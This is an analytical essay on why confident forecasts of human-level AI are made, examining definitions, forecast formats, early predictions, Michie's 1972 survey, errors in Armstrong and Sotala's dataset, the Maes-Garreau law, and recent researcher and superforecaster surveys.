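# Confident Predictions of Human-Level AI: Hype, the Growth of Computing, or Who Makes the Forecasts

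## The question and the terms it needs

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that performs about as well as people across nearly all intellectual tasks. Researchers, entrepreneurs and writers have forecast its arrival since the 1950s, some with great confidence. Several of the early dates passed without human-level AI arriving, and people kept making confident forecasts.

*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) identifies a 1983 piece by Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction writer, as the first statement in print that a "technological singularity" was inevitable. He meant a point at which machines more intelligent than people would transform human life beyond anything we can foresee. Vinge was surer of the outcome than of how engineers would reach it. In IEEE Spectrum's *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away* (2017), a collection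 of short answers from ten technologists and futurists, the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that by 2029 machines would match and then exceed people in the areas where people were still ahead. In January 2025 Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, wrote on his blog that "we are now confident we know how to build AGI", as TIME reported. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is the usual industry name for human-level AI.

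Vinge was confident that human-level AI would arrive, Kurzweil about when, and Altman about how to build it. All three spoke before anyone had built it. What best explains predictions like these? One answer is commercial hype. Another is the steady growth of computing, which makes human-level AI look like the next step in a trend. A third is selection, because the people who make such forecasts, and the forecasts that reach the public, may be a poor sample of informed opinion. Forecasters often mean different events, so it helps to know what they are predicting before weighing these answers.

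### What counts as human-level

OpenAI has historically defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, prefers to define it as a machine that can do the cognitive things people can typically do, as he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in the interview *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*. A system passes his test if it reaches human performance on a very wide range of tasks and people who then search hard for a cognitive task where it falls short cannot find one. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy published a forecasting report with a higher bar, under which programs must do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, within a limit on cost.

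The definitions are loose enough that people disagree about whether AGI has already arrived. In September 2026 Legg said it was premature to declare AGI achieved, after executives at Nvidia and OpenAI had made such claims, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*.

In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked researchers who had published at leading AI venues about two versions of the event. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Full automation of labour exists when the same is true of every occupation. For both, they told respondents to ignore work for which being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider what is feasible rather than what employers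 adopt. Both definitions are much stricter than OpenAI's, because a system could outperform people at most valuable work and still fail at some tasks, and because both survey definitions include physical labour.

The IEEE Spectrum answers show how far apart two dates can be when they refer to different events. The magazine asked when we would have computers as capable as the brain. Kurzweil answered in terms of capabilities and said 2029. The roboticist Rodney Brooks changed the question to when machines would be recognisably as intelligent *and as conscious* as humans, and said it would take well over a hundred years. Some of the gap may reflect a disagreement about the pace of technology, since Brooks is plainly less impressed by the trend. But Kurzweil's answer did not mention consciousness, and Brooks gave no date for capability alone, so nobody can tell from these answers how much the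 two men really disagree.

Legg's later forecasts avoid that problem because one person gives dates for two events. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, he gives even odds of "minimal AGI", an agent that handles the cognitive tasks most people typically perform, by 2028. He expects "full AGI", which would also cover exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories, three to six years after that. In ITPro Today's *DeepMind Co-founder* (2024), Legg stood by 2028 for AGI itself but said that practical use was "decades away" because costs must fall and robotics must mature.

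Even carefully worded questions can produce answers that seem inconsistent. Grace and colleagues found that respondents expected full automation of labour roughly seventy years later than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), although a machine that can do every task would seem able to do every job. They do not know why. Respondents asked about occupations had first considered particular ones, including truck driver and surgeon, which may have made full automation seem harder. They may also have been thinking of physical work or adoption, regardless of the instructions.

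Some forecasters predict AGI without defining it. The last of the nine predictions in the *State of AI Report 2026*, by the investor Nathan Benaich, reads only "AGI 2027". Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean commentary on the report, that nobody will know how to score this prediction.

### Point dates, medians and distributions

A forecaster can state a date in at least three ways, and the word "confident" means something different for each.

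Kurzweil's forecast of 2029 is a point date with no probability attached, so the listener has to judge from his tone whether he thinks the event 55 or 95 per cent likely by then. The forecast fails if the event has not happened by the end of 2029.

A median is the year by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. Legg's 2028 forecast for AGI is a median, and a median on its own expresses no confidence. Legg has said he would not be surprised if AGI had not arrived by then, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *谷歌 DeepMind 联合创始人：到 2028 年人类有 50% 的可能实现 AGI*. If 2028 ends without AGI, he should lose some credibility, but far less than someone who had put the chance at 90 per cent.

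A full probability distribution assigns a chance to every year. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25 per cent chance by 2027, 50 per cent by 2034 and 75 per cent by 2045. The middle half of his probability covers eighteen years, and a quarter lies beyond 2045 or on "never". The spread is lopsided, with seven years between the 25 per cent date and the median but eleven between the median and the 75 per cent date, as is natural for an event that cannot happen in the past but could be very far off. A confident forecaster puts most of the probability into a few years. By that measure Alexander is not confident, though a headline could truthfully say that he sees a real chance of AGI by 2027. Brooks, who all but ruled out his version of the event for the next hundred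 years, is very confident.

Group forecasts add another layer. Grace and colleagues asked each respondent for three pairs of a year and a probability, and fitted a smooth cumulative curve to them. Write *F*<sub>i</sub>(*t*) for respondent *i*'s probability that the event has happened by year *t*. With *n* respondents, the group's curve is the plain average:

*F*(*t*) = (1/*n*) × [*F*<sub>1</sub>(*t*) + … + *F*<sub>n</sub>(*t*)]

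The headline date is the year in which *F*(*t*) reaches one half, which may not be anyone's own median. Suppose one researcher is certain that HLMI will arrive by 2035 and another is certain that it will not arrive before 2100. Their average probability is 50 per cent from 2035 until 2100, although neither researcher would give that probability for any year in that period. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, notes that the analyst must use judgement in both the fitting and the averaging.

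The form of the question also affects the answers, even when the definition of HLMI stays the same. Some respondents gave the years in which HLMI would reach set probabilities, and the 50 per cent point in their combined answers was 17 years away. Others gave probabilities for set years, and the 50 per cent point in theirs was 34 years away. A gap that large is a good reason to distrust any single year, including the median of a large sample.

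### Three explanations

Hype here means promises about a technology that go beyond the evidence and help those who make them win money, staff or attention. Some predictions are made in settings that make this suspicion easy to understand. Mint's *5 bold predictions on AI, gold prices, Anthropic, Nvidia and real estate* reports that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher with an investment fund, put AGI around 2027–2028 in a letter to investors dated 28 November 2026. Days later, according to Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026), Altman told a conference of Amazon Web Services, which offers OpenAI's models to its customers, that OpenAI's next class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe. Neither setting shows that the speaker doubts his own words. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, told the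 US Congress that people in policy circles often take AGI for a pipe dream or a "marketing ploy", while engineers at the large companies pursue it in earnest. Her testimony, which Fisher and Severini quote, suggests something milder than hype, namely motivated belief, which is sincere but partly shaped by the prospect of gain.

The explanation from computing starts with the information revolution, the long fall in the cost of storing, moving and processing information since the middle of the twentieth century. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber told IEEE Spectrum that computing has become about ten times cheaper every five years since Konrad Zuse built the first working program-controlled computer. Over 75 years, that is fifteen tenfold drops, or a factor of a million billion. He therefore expected cheap devices with the raw power of a human brain "soon". Someone who has watched this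 trend for a whole career may well come to see human-level AI as a matter of waiting. In the same feature, the philosopher Nick Bostrom accepted that hardware should roughly match the brain before too long, but thought progress in algorithms was harder to predict. The argument from computing depends heavily on whether better hardware leads to better algorithms.

Selection, by contrast, requires no mistake or bad faith from any individual. It can begin with who answers a survey. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) discusses a well-known survey by Vincent Müller and Bostrom, in which 72 of the 170 respondents had attended a conference on AGI. They were the largest group and the most willing to reply. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, surveyed people at three AI conferences and found that those at the meeting on human-level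 AI gave more optimistic timelines with less uncertainty, which makes them more confident in the sense set out above.

Selection can also affect which forecasts the public hears, because a journalist can more easily make a headline from a date like 2029 than from a vague or distant forecast. Ruchir Puri of IBM told IEEE Spectrum that it would be "a while" before anyone could answer its question properly. The economist Robin Hanson's forecast was within about a century if brain emulation works, and two to four centuries if it does not.

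The three explanations are partly compatible because they answer partly different questions. Hype concerns why people make such forecasts in public and in such strong terms, the growth of computing concerns why they believe them, and selection concerns why we hear them from these people and not from others. All three could apply to Legg. He traces his belief to a book by Kurzweil that he read in 2001, where he found the claim that computing power and data would both grow exponentially for decades. He also recalls that people who thought AGI was a century away saw no reason to work on its safety, so those who did work on it disproportionately expected AGI sooner. He now speaks for a company that sells AI, which may affect how often he repeats the forecast and how widely it spreads. His job explains the date less convincingly, because he published the 2028 forecast on his blog at the end of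 2011 and has kept to it since, although he already had a young company to promote when he wrote it.

Motives are not always commercial, either. According to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026), Demis Hassabis, another co-founder of DeepMind, now expects AGI in two to three years and has acknowledged that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take the technology seriously. A person can speak forcefully for that reason and still believe everything they say.

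### What caused a prediction, and whether it is right

All three explanations concern where predictions come from, not whether they are likely to come true. Public argument about AI often confuses the two questions. For example, the investor Marc Andreessen has dismissed some of those who warn about AI as "self-interested opportunists", company heads who would profit from rules that shut out competitors. But Andreessen invests in AI and would profit from the absence of such rules. If a financial interest were enough to refute a claim, it would refute his claims as well as theirs, without any evidence about AI.

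Fisher and Severini report that Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited AI researchers, attributes the split between optimists and pessimists about AI to mood, and his own worry to being "mildly depressed". If he is right about himself, his temperament causes his worry, but that has no bearing on how large the danger is. Philosophers use the term "genetic fallacy" for treating a belief's origin as proof that it is true or false.

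The origin of a forecast can still matter in a more limited way. If a founder would have announced "AGI in two years" whatever the laboratory's results were, the announcement is no evidence about those results. A listener should then rely on the other evidence, which may point to an early date or a late one, and should not conclude that AGI must be far off because an interested party said it was near. Selection calls for a similar correction. Many confident forecasts are weak evidence if only confident people came forward, but any argument they give still has to be judged on its merits.

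## Has human-level AI always been twenty years away?

The forecasts published between 1950 and 2012 only partly support the common belief that forecasters have always put human-level AI about twenty years away. Several founders of the field did expect it within a few decades, but most of the computer scientists who answered a 1972 survey did not. The best-known study behind the belief used a small sample that its authors partly misread. If forecasters had predicted human-level AI in about twenty years in 1960, 1980 and 2000, we would suspect a habit, and the forecasts would be poor evidence about AI.

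### What a constant distance would mean

Take the "distance" of a forecast to be the number of years between the forecast and the date it gives. If *T*(*t*) is the date that people give in year *t*, the distance is

*D*(*t*) = *T*(*t*) − *t*

If someone predicts in 1970 that human-level AI will arrive in 2000, and still predicts 2000 in 1990, the wait they forecast falls from thirty years to ten. It stays at twenty years if they predict 1990 in 1970 and 2010 in 1990, because the predicted date has slipped by a year for every year that passed.

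Forecasters who claim to see steady progress should expect human-level AI to get closer, so it is suspicious if they keep placing it twenty years away. Setbacks could add to the remaining work, but they would have to cancel the progress almost exactly, decade after decade, to keep the distance the same. It is more likely that forecasters find the number convenient. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012), the study behind much of the claim that human-level AI is always twenty years away, describes how that could work. A forecaster who says 15 to 25 years gets credit for working on something important, and nobody can prove the forecast wrong during the forecaster's current career. A commenter on Stuart Armstrong's blog post *AI timeline predictions* suggested that people forget predictions even before the forecaster retires.

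A forecaster can, however, be right to keep saying "twenty years" if the event is equally likely to happen in any year. A radioactive atom with a half-life of twenty years has an even chance of decaying in the next twenty years, however long it has already lasted. Human-level AI would be similar if it depended on one missing idea that was equally likely to occur to somebody in any year. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish between "grind", where enough work of a familiar kind produces the result, and "insight", where somebody has to think of something new. Repeatedly predicting human-level AI in twenty years counts heavily against a forecaster who expects it to come from grind, but hardly at all against one who expects it to come from an insight.

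When a forecaster settles on a date and sees no reason to change it, the time remaining should shrink each year. Shane Legg's forecast of 2028 was seventeen years away when he published it in 2011 and is now about two years away. This does not show that the forecast is right, since he may be keeping the date out of stubbornness, but it does show that he is not repeating a fixed number of years.

### The early optimists

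Luke Muehlhauser found the original texts of many early forecasts and read them in context for his Open Philanthropy report, *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (2016). He places the peak of AI hype between 1956 and 1973.

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, said in a 1957 talk that there were already "machines that think, that learn, and that create". He expected them to handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind "in a visible future", and a computer to be world chess champion within ten years. In 1960 he wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because the same passage leaves people with the jobs in which they have a comparative advantage, such as handling objects in rough surroundings and serving customers face to face. But this is weaker evidence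 than Muehlhauser suggests, because comparative advantage would leave people with the tasks where the machines' lead is smallest even if machines could do everything.

Marvin Minsky, another founder, was more careful in 1961, when he said that "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence". By 1967 he was convinced that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. The most extreme forecast attributed to him is probably not his. In 1970 the journalist Brad Darrach quoted him in *Life* magazine as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it and wrote a long rebuttal. Another researcher Darrach had interviewed said that many of the article's quotations were imaginary or out of context, and Darrach also got Alan Turing's first name wrong,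 calling him "Ronald".

The mathematician I. J. Good left the best record of how one optimist's predictions changed. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take twenty years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or about 13 to 30 years, if anyone managed it within a century. In 1962 he guessed 1978 for machines that would set off an explosive growth in science. In 1970 he put a machine far more intelligent than any person at around 1994, give or take ten years. The predicted events differed slightly, but his central guesses were 20, 16 and 24 years away, which is close to the stereotype of the forecaster for whom AI is always twenty years off.

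Other eminent people at the time disagreed with the optimists. In 1950, Turing expected it to take fifty years for a machine to pass his conversational test 30 per cent of the time. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than us were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. At a panel discussion in 1961, John McCarthy, a leading AI researcher, tried and failed to talk John Pierce of Bell Labs out of his doubts. When Minsky offered bets on what computers would eventually do, Pierce asked, "how long do we have to wait? Will I live so long?" As Muehlhauser observes, most early publications in the field gave no timeline, possibly because researchers who expected slow progress had less reason to write about it.

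### Michie's survey

In 1973 the British AI researcher Donald Michie published the results of a poll from the previous year. The participants were 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in machine intelligence or close to it. Armstrong lists their estimates of the time until a computing system had the intelligence of an adult human in another blog post, *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions*. There were 63 answers:

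| Years until human-level AI | Respondents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0% |
| 10 | 1 | 2% |
| 20 | 16 | 25% |
| 50 | 20 | 32% |
| More than 50 | 26 | 41% |

The middle answer in Michie's survey was fifty years. Only one respondent chose a date less than twenty years away, although Darrach had reported two years earlier that "give us 15 years" was a common remark among AI researchers.

Katja Grace points out in *Michie and overoptimism* (2015) that Armstrong and Sotala's database has only eleven other predictions from before 1980. The 63 survey answers are therefore much better evidence of what researchers believed in the early 1970s than the famous quotations are. The answers are also less likely to overrepresent people with something exciting to announce, because the pollster approached the respondents.

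The poll has its own weaknesses. It offered only five options, so someone who expected human-level AI in 35 years had to choose between 20 and 50. Muehlhauser reads "20 years" as twenty years or less, but AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* concludes that almost all participants expected to wait more than twenty years, which fits the figures only if many of those who chose 20 meant a longer time. Nobody seems to have asked how confident the respondents were. We do not know how the pollster chose them, or whether Michie ran the poll himself.

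Most of the respondents were still too optimistic. When Grace wrote in 2015, nearly three quarters of the answers could still have come true. The fifty-year answers ran out in 2022, and 37 of the 63 answers have now turned out wrong. But if human-level AI arrived in 2032, respondents who said fifty years would have been off by only ten years out of sixty, a respectable result for a forecast made in 1972.

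A second group of experts gave a similar impression. In *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society*, Firschein, Fischler and colleagues (1973) asked AI specialists when various products of their research would appear. They described machines as "still remote" from intelligence comparable to human thought.

Researchers can have motives for making cautious statements too. Powell (2023) studied a 1972 meeting at which Michie, McCarthy and eight others discussed the social implications of their work. She argues that they were disingenuous in saying it was too early to speculate about those implications, and she connects this claim to threats to their funding. Her argument concerns social effects, not dates, but worries about funding may give researchers reasons to sound modest as well as bold.

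### The 95 predictions and the misread column

The statistical case that forecasters always put human-level AI about the same number of years away comes from Armstrong and Sotala. They used 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, which Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had collected from the literature for the non-profit Singularity Institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Ninety-five of the predictions gave a date for something like human-level AI.

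Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year. If a forecaster gave a range, Armstrong used the midpoint, and if a forecaster gave a year with a 50 per cent probability, he used that year. For a group of experts he used the median answer, so a survey such as Michie's became one entry. Some predictions were about machines slightly below or far above the human level, and he used their dates without correction. He also had to interpret phrases like "within thirty years", which could count as fifteen years if read as a range or thirty if read as an end date.

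In Armstrong and Sotala's study, predictions most often put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away. Of the 62 predictions labelled "expert", 21 fell in that range, as did 13 of the 33 labelled "non-expert". The 15 predictions that had already failed had given similar timeframes. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expert predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from past failures.

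Even taken at face value, these figures do not show that predictions have always put human-level AI twenty years away. Nearly two thirds of the predictions fell outside the 16-to-25-year band, and experts often disagreed with each other by fifty years. Armstrong's own post, *AI timeline predictions*, counted twelve predictions more than 75 years ahead. The comparison with failed predictions is also weaker than it sounds, because a forecast cannot fail until its date has passed. The fifteen failures could not have included a 1990 prediction that AI would arrive in 2050. Any set of failures will therefore consist mostly of shorter or older forecasts.

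The comparison between experts and non-experts rested on a mistake. Grace (2016) reports in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the public dataset has no column identifying experts. One of its columns on how forecasters arrived at their dates is headed "expert authority". That label seems to cover both experts who relied on their own intuition without giving further reasons and non-experts who relied on the judgement of experts. It applies to 62 predictions, the same as the number of "experts" in the study, and 33 predictions do not have it. Armstrong and Sotala agree that they misread the column.

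An AI researcher who used a model or an argument could therefore end up among the non-experts. Rodney Brooks, Ray Kurzweil, Jürgen Schmidhuber, Good and the roboticist Hans Moravec each appeared in both groups because they had explained some of their predictions but not others. Darrach, the *Life* journalist, was among the experts. Grace found only about ten entries that were obviously in the wrong group, so the labels had some meaning, but they were too unreliable to show that expertise made no difference.

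After the correction, Armstrong sorted an edited version of the dataset into four groups by occupation. The table below shows his percentages, and its last column gives the smallest group sizes that would produce them.

| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead | Implied number of predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 13 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 22 |
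| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 15 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 8 |
| All | 36% | 22% | 58 |

If the group sizes are right, the 54 per cent figure for AGI researchers represents seven predictions and the 13 per cent figure for "others" represents one. Armstrong himself called the data "incredibly sparse". The difference between AGI researchers and other AI researchers may be real, since people who think AGI is near have more reason to work on it, but there are too few predictions to establish it. If chance alone decided which of the 35 researchers in the two groups made the 13 predictions in the 10-to-25-year range, AGI researchers would account for seven or more of them about one time in nine.

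Armstrong thought that every group except "others" still favoured 10 to 25 years, though the preference is weaker than in the original study. In that study, 36 per cent of all predictions fell within a ten-year band, whereas the same share spans about 15 years in the corrected analysis.

The sample is also narrow. Muehlhauser went through 65 individual forecasts from the collection and found that 46 came from three sources. Five were by the earliest AI scientists, 18 by a close-knit circle of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 from interviews the blogger Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012. Most of the interviews appeared on LessWrong, a website MIRI had created, and the collection itself was assembled by MIRI contractors. Muehlhauser suggests that contractors from a different social network might have found quite different forecasts.

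### Whether the distance has changed

To tell whether the predicted distance has stayed constant, we need to compare early predictions with late ones, because a peak at around twenty years does not show this by itself. AI Impacts (2015), a research project on the future of AI, made this comparison with a cleaned version of the dataset. For each person, it recorded the earliest year by which they implied that human-level AI was more likely than not.

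The correlation between the year of a prediction and its distance was 0.13, so distances did not shrink as the years went by. If forecasters across the decades had all been predicting roughly the same date, later predictions would have had shorter distances and the correlation would have been strongly negative. The slightly positive correlation is the best evidence for the popular claim, but it is limited because most of the predictions were made within twenty years of one another, which left little time for a trend to appear.

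The six earliest predictions were an exception. All were shorter than the overall median of thirty years, which would happen by chance only 1.6 per cent of the time. The founders of the field seem to have been unusually optimistic, and later forecasters did not simply repeat their numbers.

Surveys show more variation. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2* lists a 2005 survey with a median date of 2085, 80 years away. The median was 2040, 31 years away, at a 2009 conference on AGI, and 2050, 39 years away, in a 2011 survey by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. At a 2006 conference marking 50 years of AI, 41 per cent of respondents said computers would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41 per cent said "never", according to AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey*. Many respondents were probably students, and some may have thought the question was partly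 about consciousness.

These surveys cannot show how opinion changed over time, because they asked different people about different things. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) notes that in most of them, the participants were either not mainly AI scientists or mainly enthusiasts for human-level AI. Still, the surveys alone would not have led anyone to the rule that AI is always twenty years away.

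Asking the same people twice would be better. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) did this with a small panel of researchers. Over three years, their combined median forecast for high-level machine intelligence moved from 2062 to 2076, but the change was not statistically significant.

### The Maes-Garreau law

Some people also suspect that forecasters choose dates to suit their own lifespans. In 2007 Kevin Kelly, an editor at *Wired*, proposed that people tend to predict that a technology they hope for will arrive just before they die, in time for them to benefit from it. He called this the Maes-Garreau law, after Pattie Maes of MIT and the writer Joel Garreau.

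Maes collected public predictions of "uploading", the transfer of a person's consciousness to a computer, and compared each date with the year the forecaster would turn seventy. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports that the years matched in every case. However, nobody kept the data, and the story comes from Kelly, who got it from Brooks. Kelly also ran a small search for predictions of the singularity. It supported only the much weaker claim that many people expect the event within their lifetimes.

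If the law held and everyone expected to live to eighty, a forecaster aged thirty would predict human-level AI in about fifty years and one aged seventy in about ten, so the predicted wait would fall steeply with age. AI Impacts found a correlation of −0.017 between age and predicted wait in the cleaned dataset, which is practically zero.

Armstrong and Sotala also tested the law by comparing each predicted date with the year the forecaster was expected to die, which they could estimate for 55 predictions. Only 12 of the 55, or 22 per cent, fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. If the dates had been spread evenly from thirty years before death to thirty years after it, about 17 per cent would have fallen in the same window, so there is no sign of the clustering that the law predicts.

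AI Impacts suggests that the law might still hold for uploading or the singularity, which could save a person from dying more directly than human-level AI would. For human-level AI, the tests count against one kind of wishful thinking, but they don't rule out the influence of hopes for money, fame or vindication, which a researcher can have at any age. AI Impacts proposes a broader test of whether people who think human-level AI will be good for society also expect it sooner.

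### "They were wrong before, so they are wrong now"

A popular argument against today's forecasts is based on the early failures. Past experts confidently predicted human-level AI by dates that have passed, and their predictions were typical of informed opinion. Today's forecasters reason in the same way and have the same biases, so their forecasts will probably fail too.

The experts did make such predictions, even without the quotation that Minsky disowned, but it is less clear how much their failure should count. Until human-level AI arrives, every prediction whose date has passed must have been wrong, whether or not predictions with later dates are any good. The fifteen failures in Armstrong and Sotala's database all concern one event that has not happened, so they are closer to one mistake that fifteen people shared than to fifteen bad weather forecasts for different days. A sceptic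 who had argued from past failures every year since 1960 would have been right so far, but would also have made the argument in the year before human-level AI arrived. That argument leads to the same conclusion whether the event is near or far, which is also the defect of always forecasting twenty years.

The claim that the optimists were typical is mostly false. Shannon, Pierce and Michie's respondents disagreed with them. According to Muehlhauser, few experts after about 1973 treated human-level AI as a medium-term possibility, partly because they had learned from earlier disappointments.

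The history of funding can give a different impression, because AI has gone through repeated booms and collapses. In 1966 a committee reported that no machine had translated a general scientific text and that none soon would, and the US government cancelled its funding for machine translation. The mathematician James Lighthill surveyed the whole field in *Artificial Intelligence* (1973), and the British government relied on his report when it ended support for AI research at all but two universities. Michie and McCarthy were among those who debated the report with him on television that June.

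Funding returned in the early 1980s for "expert systems", programs that imitate a specialist's decisions in a narrow field. One, which configured orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation, was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. The industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. In 1984 the AI researcher Drew McDermott warned his colleagues that inflated expectations could end in an "AI winter", the name people still use for these collapses.

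Muehlhauser thinks the expert-systems boom was mainly about commercial products, though people sometimes count it as a second round of false predictions about human-level AI. The collection of forecasts has only three individual predictions of human-level AI made between 1971 and 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. All three extrapolated the growth of computing power until it matched an estimate of the brain's, and had little to do with expert systems. The end of the boom discredited promises about products but didn't test anyone's predicted date for human-level AI.

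The argument also depends on the claim that today's forecasters reason as the early ones did. Some of the early optimists believed that a program that could play great chess would capture the core of human thought. Many also assumed that they would find out how people think within a few years. The underlying error, which a 1982 article in *Fortune* called the "first-step fallacy", was to get a simple program to work and assume that the same approach would lead to a useful thinking machine. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had criticised the methods of the 1960s in a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation. Muehlhauser had expected to find the report unconvincing, but judged it largely correct and for roughly the right reasons.

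A forecast made today has the same weakness as the early ones if it infers general ability from success at a few tasks. Moravec and Waltz instead inferred a machine's intelligence from the power of its hardware. Armstrong and Sotala object that this kind of forecast works only if the forecaster has shown that human-level AI needs no new insights, and they found that many forecasters had not done so. They think the poor record of past forecasts is a reason to be much less certain of any date, so a confident "not for a century" is as hard to defend as a confident "within ten years".

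## What different groups of forecasters say now

Several executives at leading AI companies and a few specialist forecasters expect something close to human-level AI by about 2028. Forecasts from the largest surveys and panels fall in the 2040s or around 2050. The group of researchers with the longest survey record has moved its date eighteen years earlier since 2022, a much larger change than the number of years that have passed.

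### Published AI researchers

Since 2016, AI Impacts has run four surveys on HLMI among researchers who publish at leading AI venues. Grace and colleagues report the results of the first three. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) covers the fourth, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The table shows when each event reaches a 50 per cent chance in the researchers' combined forecast.

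| Asked | HLMI | Years away | Full automation of labour | Gap between the two dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 37 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 | 56 years |

Some accounts give 2059 for the second survey, because AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* puts the wait at 37 years.

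Between 2016 and 2022 the forecast date for HLMI hardly moved, so the wait fell by a little over one year for each year that passed. The date then moved thirteen years earlier in a little over a year, and another five years earlier in the next fourteen months. If forecasters always put human-level AI twenty years away, the wait would have stayed the same. The wait was 39 years in the 2011 survey by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and 45 years in 2016, so there is no sign that it was already falling before 2016, although the two surveys asked different people different questions.

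The jump in 2023 probably reflects a real change in opinion. AI Impacts had added four venues to the original two, but respondents from the new venues held similar opinions to the rest. Grace and colleagues also tested the change among respondents who gave years for set probabilities, and found it far too large to be chance. Even respondents who gave probabilities for set years, a format that produces later dates, put HLMI 34 years away, closer than the previous year's combined figure.

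OpenAI's release of ChatGPT between the two surveys may have changed researchers' general impression of AI more than their view of particular tasks. The 2022 and 2023 surveys shared 32 questions about narrower milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a best-selling novel. On average, the dates for these came only one year closer, and eleven moved later. Part of the contrast with HLMI arises because researchers in 2023 put all but six of 39 milestones within ten years, which leaves little room for a large move. But of the 18 tasks that AI Impacts had also asked about in 2016, 15 had moved later, while the date for HLMI had moved closer.

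The December 2024 answers are now about two years old, and Portfolio notes that they were more than 18 months old when AI Impacts published them. If researchers have kept revising their forecasts at roughly the recent rate, they would now give a date earlier than 2042.

### One survey, two very different dates

The dates for HLMI and for full automation of labour have both moved earlier since 2022, and the gap between them has narrowed, but in the latest survey they were still 56 years apart, at 2042 and 2098. A writer can therefore make it look as though researchers expect human-level AI fairly soon, or don't, by choosing which date to quote.

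Part of the gap probably comes from one of the questions asked just before the one about full automation. Respondents had to think of an existing occupation that would be among the last to become automatable, and estimate when that would happen. Someone who has just answered with a date in the 2120s would be inconsistent if they then said that machines will be able to do every job by 2050. Respondents who estimated a date for HLMI didn't have to identify such an occupation first, and many may not have thought about the hardest tasks. They were also told to assume that science would continue without major disruption, which would tend to make their dates earlier. The question about full automation didn't include that instruction.

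Neither date has a good claim to be what researchers "really" think. The later one is not necessarily more considered, because a person who concentrates on a single hard occupation may forget that machines able to do every other job, including AI research, could speed up work on the last one. Adamczewski therefore combines the 2023 answers to both questions and recommends quoting a range, with a 20 per cent chance by 2048 and an 80 per cent chance by 2103. That 55-year range is too wide for the forecast to be called confident.

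The researchers' combined forecast in 2023 still gave a 10 per cent chance of HLMI by 2027. Since that figure is an average, it could come from many researchers who each thought 2027 barely possible or from a minority who thought it likely.

### Expert panel and superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly questions AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. The institute puts the same questions to members of the public and to superforecasters, who have a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments, usually on short-range questions. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in April and May 2026 the median expert expected AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

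AGI here means a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the job's useful non-physical tasks. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. This definition is demanding for office work, but it excludes the physical tasks that HLMI includes.

Both dates come with a condition that headlines can easily lose. Panellists first gave the probability that AGI would arrive before 2100, and the median answer was 80 per cent. They then gave a year on the assumption that it would. For a forecaster who gave the median expert's answers to both questions, the overall chance by year *t* is

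*P*(AGI by *t*) = 0.8 × *P*(AGI by *t*, given AGI before 2100)

The overall chance by 2050 is then 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 per cent. For the overall chance to reach 50 per cent, the conditional probability must reach 0.5 / 0.8, or 62.5 per cent. The experts put the conditional probability at 50 per cent by 2050 and 75 per cent by 2065, and a straight line between those points reaches 62.5 per cent in about 2057. This estimate is rough because the two medians may belong to different people, but it suggests that the condition makes the panel look about seven years more optimistic than it is.

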